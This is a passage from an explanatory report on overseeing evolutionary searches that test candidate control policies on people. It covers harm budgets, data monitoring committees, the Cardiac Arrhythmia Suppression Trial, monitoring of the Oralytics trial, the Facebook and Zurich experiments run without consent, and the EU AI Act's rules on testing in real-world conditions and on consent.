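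Harm to bystanders may not appear in the search's records. A delivery robot's log may show a sudden stop but not the cyclist who swerved to avoid the robot. Complaints, insurance claims and reports from building staff can reveal some of this missing harm.

A budget can fail to limit total harm if each restart resets it. If an operator uses up a budget of 20 stumbles, then changes a few settings and restarts three times with a new budget each time, the four searches can cause 80 stumbles while each stays within its limit. Parallel searches with separate budgets cause the same problem. The budget should cover all searches with the same purpose, and a restart should start from the harm count of the search it replaces.

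The review should also look at each generation, not only the final total. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a low average cost can hide frequent or large overruns, and reports both how often a method exceeds its budget and by how much. In one of its comparisons, one method went over in 15.8 per cent of cases by about 13 units, and another in 12.3 per cent by about 20, so neither the frequency nor the size of the overruns alone shows which method did more damage.

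A reviewer should ask for:

- the dated plan, with the definition of a harm event, the budget, the halt limits and every later change
- a list of all candidates, including those that never ran, with their parents and the reason each one left the search
- a record of every run, with its length, the machine, the people involved and why it ended
- all emergency stops, rescues by a backup controller and decisions to overrule a screen or stopping rule
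- the pooled harm count over time, and the delay between reaching a limit and halting
- follow-up results, repair records and complaints from outsiders
- the harm counts of earlier, abandoned and parallel searches
- every statistical test that someone used to accept a candidate, including the failed ones

Suppose these records are complete and show 12 stumbles against a budget of 20. The search stayed within its budget, but perhaps partly by luck. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the expected total is 19.4. If that were the true figure, an identical search would have about a 40 per cent chance of exceeding 20 stumbles, so the operator shouldn't assume the next one will cause at most 12.

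## Oversight and consent when people are exposed

Harm limits and stopping rules protect people only if someone applies them, and the person running a search may be reluctant to, having spent months on it and believing that the next generation will be better. Clinical trials therefore give some decisions to other people. Participants decide whether to take part, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and in riskier trials a data monitoring committee watches the results as they come in.

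### Data monitoring committees

A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who review a trial's results at intervals and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. According to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), most committees consist of doctors from the relevant specialty and people experienced in running trials, and each should include a biostatistician. An especially risky trial may also need a medical ethicist. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, usually appoints the members. Apart from payment for this work, members should have no financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, no other role in the trial and no strong known views about the treatment.

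Many trials are blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the treatment. This keeps their expectations from affecting the results. The monitoring committee sees unblinded results, with benefits and harms listed separately for each group. The ethics committee generally sees only the combined figures. A combined figure of 14 heart attacks among 200 people could mean seven in each group, or 12 in the treated group and two in the other.

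The committee is independent partly because anyone with a stake in the trial might misuse these results. For example, a sponsor who saw them midway could adjust the design to favour its product. The FDA advises that even the committee should not redesign a trial after seeing unblinded results.

After most reviews, the committee recommends continuing the trial as planned. Otherwise, it can recommend stopping the whole trial, dropping one treatment, lowering a dose, excluding people at particular risk, or pausing to resolve a doubt. It can also recommend telling participants about a new risk and asking for their consent again.

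The sponsor makes the final decision about stopping. In medicine, regulators and ethics committees can ask a sponsor why it ignored advice to stop, but a search outside medicine may have nobody who can do this. The plan for such a search should therefore let the committee halt it immediately and leave any argument for later.

US regulations require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency research that proceeds without informed consent from every participant. The FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious injury. In July 2026, the FDA still listed its 2024 guidance on these committees as a draft that was not in effect, so its 2006 guidance still applies.

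### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether it did, using three drugs. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, and compared it with a placebo only in patients for whom it did.

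In April 1989, the monitoring committee recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Echt, Liebson and colleagues published the final counts in 1991 in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. The average follow-up was ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
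| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

No single doctor could have noticed this. A doctor with 20 patients on the drugs would have lost 1.7 on average, compared with 0.7 if they had been on placebo, and sudden deaths are not surprising after a heart attack. The harm became visible only when someone compared the two groups across many hospitals. A search needs the same comparison, with runs of the safe seed in place of the placebo.

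The drugs had also suppressed irregular heartbeats, as the doctors intended. An evolutionary search that scored treatments on that effect would have kept both drugs as parents.

The third drug, moricizine, had shown no such harm by then, so the trial continued with it. This part of the trial also stopped early, in 1991. *Effect of the Antiarrhythmic Agent Moricizine on Survival after Myocardial Infarction* reports that 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest during the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it. Continuing was defensible on the evidence available in 1989, but when one candidate proves harmful, closely related ones deserve suspicion even if they have shown no harm themselves.

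### A committee for a fast search

A committee that meets every few months is too slow for most searches. In the exoskeleton study with eight control laws per generation, ten generations would take 160 minutes of walking, so the search could end before the committee met. The FDA acknowledges this problem in short trials and suggests pausing before each dose increase or appointing an independent monitor who can act faster.

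Both ideas suit a search. Automatic limits can end dangerous runs, and an independent person in the room can stop the session. The full committee can meet before the first generation, after any halt, and before longer runs of the final policies.

The FDA also discusses adaptive trials, in which researchers plan in advance how results may change the trial, for example by dropping a dose. It suggests that a separate committee carry out complicated changes so that the monitoring committee can concentrate on safety. In an evolutionary search, the software makes the changes by choosing parents. The monitoring committee can leave that choice to the software and check whether it follows the plan and whether its candidates hurt people more often than the safe seed does.

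The members should also discuss hypothetical results with the operator before the search starts. For example, would the search continue if three of the first eight control laws made the wearer stumble?

One committee can oversee several related trials and combine what it learns from them. In a search over policies, this would prevent an operator from starting over with a new safety budget each time the old one runs out.

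International rules on adaptive trials are also unfinished. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines, endorsed a draft of *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, for public consultation. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reported that companies objected to having to justify an adaptive design when other designs seem to need less justification. Their objection is reasonable when the only adaptation is a chance to stop early. But a search that generates new candidates as it goes departs much further from a fixed design, and its operator should be able to explain why a simpler method with fewer runs wouldn't be enough.

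### Learning algorithms inside clinical trials

Some clinical trials already use an algorithm that learns from participants as the trial proceeds. In Oralytics, a trial for people at risk of dental disease, the algorithm decides when to send a phone message encouraging participants to brush their teeth, and adjusts its decisions as brushing data arrive.

In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain how the team supervised the algorithm. They argue that such an algorithm needs "fidelity", meaning that it must work as intended throughout the trial, to protect participants and keep the data useful for later analysis. The researchers cannot improve the algorithm whenever they have a better idea, because that would make it a different trial that nobody could repeat. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning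 Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the design decisions that the team therefore had to make before the trial began.

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) covers Oralytics and a second trial, MiWaves, which aimed to reduce cannabis use. The teams listed possible faults in advance, graded them red, yellow or green by severity, and prepared fallback rules. If a participant's data fail to arrive, for example, the system can decide by a random draw with a fixed probability instead of using a bad estimate.

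The monitoring found ordinary software faults: servers that had run out of memory, a database that took too long to respond, and failed connections to an outside data source. None of them involved the algorithm learning something harmful. The fallback rules kept participants from going without any treatment and kept incorrect data out of the analysis.

The same faults could injure someone when the search tests candidates on people. If the database stalls between two runs, a brace may keep the previous candidate's settings while the software records the score under the next candidate's name. A dangerous control law could then get a safe one's score and be selected as a parent for later candidates. A suitable fallback would be to load the safe seed, discard the score, and repeat the run only after someone has found the fault.

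Oralytics is weaker evidence about how to supervise physical risks. The algorithm chooses only whether to send a message, so the worst it can do is annoy people or fail to remind them. The reviewers also knew both options before the trial started, whereas an evolutionary search creates its options as it runs.

### Experiments on people who don't know

Online companies can run a search on millions of people without asking them. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some saw fewer posts with positive words, some saw fewer with negative words, and control groups had posts removed at random. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote.

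Many people were angry, more about the lack of consent than the size of the effect. The researchers had argued that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's data policy on joining. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had conducted the experiment itself. In a later expression of concern, the journal noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules for federally funded research, but said the study may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

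As with the GPT-4o update, a tiny average effect could hide much stronger reactions in a few vulnerable people. Facebook could not exclude them because participants didn't know they were taking part.

Facebook then set up an internal review. *Evolving the IRB* (Jackman and Kanerva, 2016) describes staff training and a process in which managers can approve a proposal or refer it to a wider group with expertise in areas such as law and ethics. Internal reviewers can work quickly and understand the product well, but they work for the company that wants the results, a conflict of interest that monitoring committees are supposed to avoid.

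University review has its own weaknesses. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, to measure how persuasive the comments were. Some accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Some comments were tailored to the reader's age, gender and politics, which a program had guessed from the reader's earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its users learned of the experiment only in April 2025.

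The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also replaced the arguments they had proposed with personalized ones without consulting the committee again. The university issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

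The researchers had defended the study partly by saying that a person checked every comment before it was posted. The checkers were also the people running the experiment. Such a check can catch an abusive comment, but it can't make up for deceiving people about who they are talking to.

Automated searches make these problems harder. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) raised the issue for systems that choose and run their own experiments. In an ordinary A/B test, someone at least decides to experiment and knows what the two versions are. An autonomous system may experiment continuously, so there is no obvious moment to review the plan or ask for consent.

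Exploration can also expose some groups more than others. Suppose a website runs a separate search for each language, and each search needs 10,000 visits to untested pages. If the site has 90,000 English-speaking visitors and 10,000 Welsh-speaking ones, 11 per cent of English speakers see an untested page, but all the Welsh speakers do. Limiting the share of each group that sees untested pages would prevent this, though the smaller group's search would take longer.

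### Objections to fair comparisons

People's objections are not always a good guide to harm. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow steps that prevent infections. The director can print the steps on the doctors' badges, put them on posters, or randomly assign patients to doctors who use one or the other to see which works better. Participants often approved of using either method for everyone but disapproved of the comparison.

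This result is strange because a hospital that imposes one method without testing it is also experimenting on its patients, but learns nothing. The objection persisted among people with more scientific knowledge. If it is widespread, companies have a reason to make untested changes for everyone or to keep their comparisons secret.

Other researchers dispute how general it is. In *Critical Condition* (2020), Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than the worst version it tested. They argue that people judge an experiment by the worst thing that could happen to someone in it.

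That standard seems reasonable for an evolutionary search, where many candidates are policies nobody would impose on everyone without testing. Meyer and colleagues' argument is persuasive when an operator wants to compare two well-tested finalists, but much less so for the first generation, in which the worst candidate may be far worse than the safe seed.

### The EU's rules on real-world testing

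Articles 60 and 61 of the European Union's AI Act regulate the testing of high-risk AI systems on people before the systems go on sale. They have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended them to more products and added Article 60a for others. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but not the testing rules. It also postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, so it may be unclear for a while how strictly authorities can enforce the rules that were not postponed.

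Article 60 covers sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, along with AI in products such as medical devices. Article 60a covers AI in vehicles, aircraft and, since the July change, machinery. If their AI counts as high-risk, a medical brace could come under Article 60 and a delivery robot under Article 60a. An ordinary experiment to improve a web page usually comes under neither. The table follows the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

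| | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|
| Where operators can use it | throughout the EU | only in countries that adopt their own framework |
| Testing plan | the authority approves it, and silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law rules that out | the operator and the authority must agree on it |
| Consent and the right to withdraw | required | required |
| Longest duration | six months, plus six more with notice and an explanation | the same |
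| Serious incidents | report them, then fix the problem, suspend the testing or end it | the same |
| People can reverse and disregard the AI's decisions | required | not among the listed conditions |

Qualified people must oversee the testing, and the authorities can inspect it without warning. The company is liable for any damage under ordinary liability law.

The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which probably covers many university exoskeleton studies. These studies still need whatever ethical review national law requires. The Act also generally exempts a company's laboratory work on a product it is developing, but not tests in real-world conditions.

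A reversibility condition makes sense for administrative decisions, such as a wrongful loan refusal that a bank can withdraw, but a push that makes someone fall cannot be undone. The operator of a medical brace could perhaps meet the condition by giving the wearer a stop button and a backup controller, though these would reverse only the change in control law, not an injury. Leaving the condition out for machinery is therefore understandable, but it makes the other safeguards more important.

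The definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It includes death, serious harm to health and serious damage to property, so a stumble caught by a harness would not count. An operator who recorded only what the law requires them to report would miss most of the early warnings.

Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent before testing begins. The operator must explain the nature and purpose of the testing, any possible inconvenience, the conditions and expected duration, the right to leave at any time without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. Participants get a dated copy of their consent.

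These rules fit the wearer of a brace better than the people around a delivery robot. *Article 61* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a subject of real-world testing as a person who participates in it. It is unclear whether a cyclist who swerves around the robot has participated, and an operator can't collect signatures from everyone on a pavement. Since bystanders can't consent or withdraw, they should face much less risk than volunteers. For instance, the robot could stay at walking pace until its candidate policies have passed tests in a closed yard.

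### Consenting to candidates that don't exist yet

Researchers running a drug trial can describe each treatment a patient might get. In an evolutionary search, nobody can describe the tenth generation of candidates when the wearer signs the consent form, because those candidates depend on the results of the first nine generations. Article 61 does not mention this situation. The operator could meet its wording by describing the search as a whole, but the wearer might still not understand enough to make a real choice.

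This consent can be informed. People can sensibly agree to unknowns within a known range, and the operator can describe that range in terms that matter to them. Suppose the search has 1,000 two-minute runs, shared equally among four wearers, and the plan predicts 14 stumbles in all. Each wearer should expect three or four stumbles and has about a 97 per cent chance of at least one. The operator can state this on the consent form, along with the maximum torque, how the harness works, the worst injury the engineers think possible and the total walking time of about eight hours per wearer.

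The prediction may be wrong, because it assumes that 10 per cent of the candidates are bad. If half of them are, each wearer should expect seven or eight stumbles, and a person who agreed to three or four has not agreed to that. Tying consent to the halt limits on total harm would make sense. If the search reached eight stumbles by the end of the second generation, it would stop, and the wearers would hear the new figures before anyone asked them to continue. The operator should also ask for consent again before the search leaves the range of settings on the form.

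Under Article 60, people who withdraw can have their personal data deleted, but withdrawing does not affect what the operator has already done. An evolutionary search will already have used their scores to help choose the parents of the current generation, and deleting the scores does not undo that. A control law tuned to one person's walk may also reveal something about that person. The simplest answer is to explain all this to people before they agree to take part.

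### Approving each candidate or the procedure

Ethics committees already approve procedures, such as a plan for raising a drug's dose, and don't meet again before every step as long as the researchers follow the plan. The FDA also lets makers of medical devices with AI get some future changes authorized in advance, together with the tests each change must pass. But the substance in a dose trial stays the same, and the plan for a device describes the kinds of change to expect, whereas the changes produced by random variation are harder to describe in advance.

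Checking each candidate is sometimes practical. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need about 17 hours for 200 candidates, which is reasonable if a bad one could break someone's leg. This kind of review works for a control law with four settings, since a physiotherapist can see that a push comes too late in the stride, but not for a neural network or for a website that creates new pages faster than anyone can look at them.

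Approving only the procedure, rather than each candidate policy, is defensible if the reviewers know the worst candidate it could produce and would accept that candidate running for as long as the plan allows. The average candidate is less informative because the wearer experiences each one individually. With four settings, engineers can test all 16 combinations of the highest and lowest values on a rig. They should also test some values in between, where a machine may vibrate more than it does at either extreme.

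When a candidate policy is a neural network, the limits have to come from outside it. A separate device can cap the torque and cut the power whatever the network does, and the reviewers can then examine the cap. They should approve specific versions of the cap, the screening tests, the stopping rules and the software that creates candidates, and they should review any change to these. The Zurich researchers' switch to personalized arguments was a change of this kind.

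Approval of the procedure should also expire when exposure increases. If a committee has accepted two-minute runs in a harness, half an hour on the street needs new approval. Only a few candidate policies remain by that stage, so people can review each one separately. If nobody can say what the worst candidate would do even with the caps in place, the reviewers do not know what they would be approving, and the search should stay in simulation or on a test rig.
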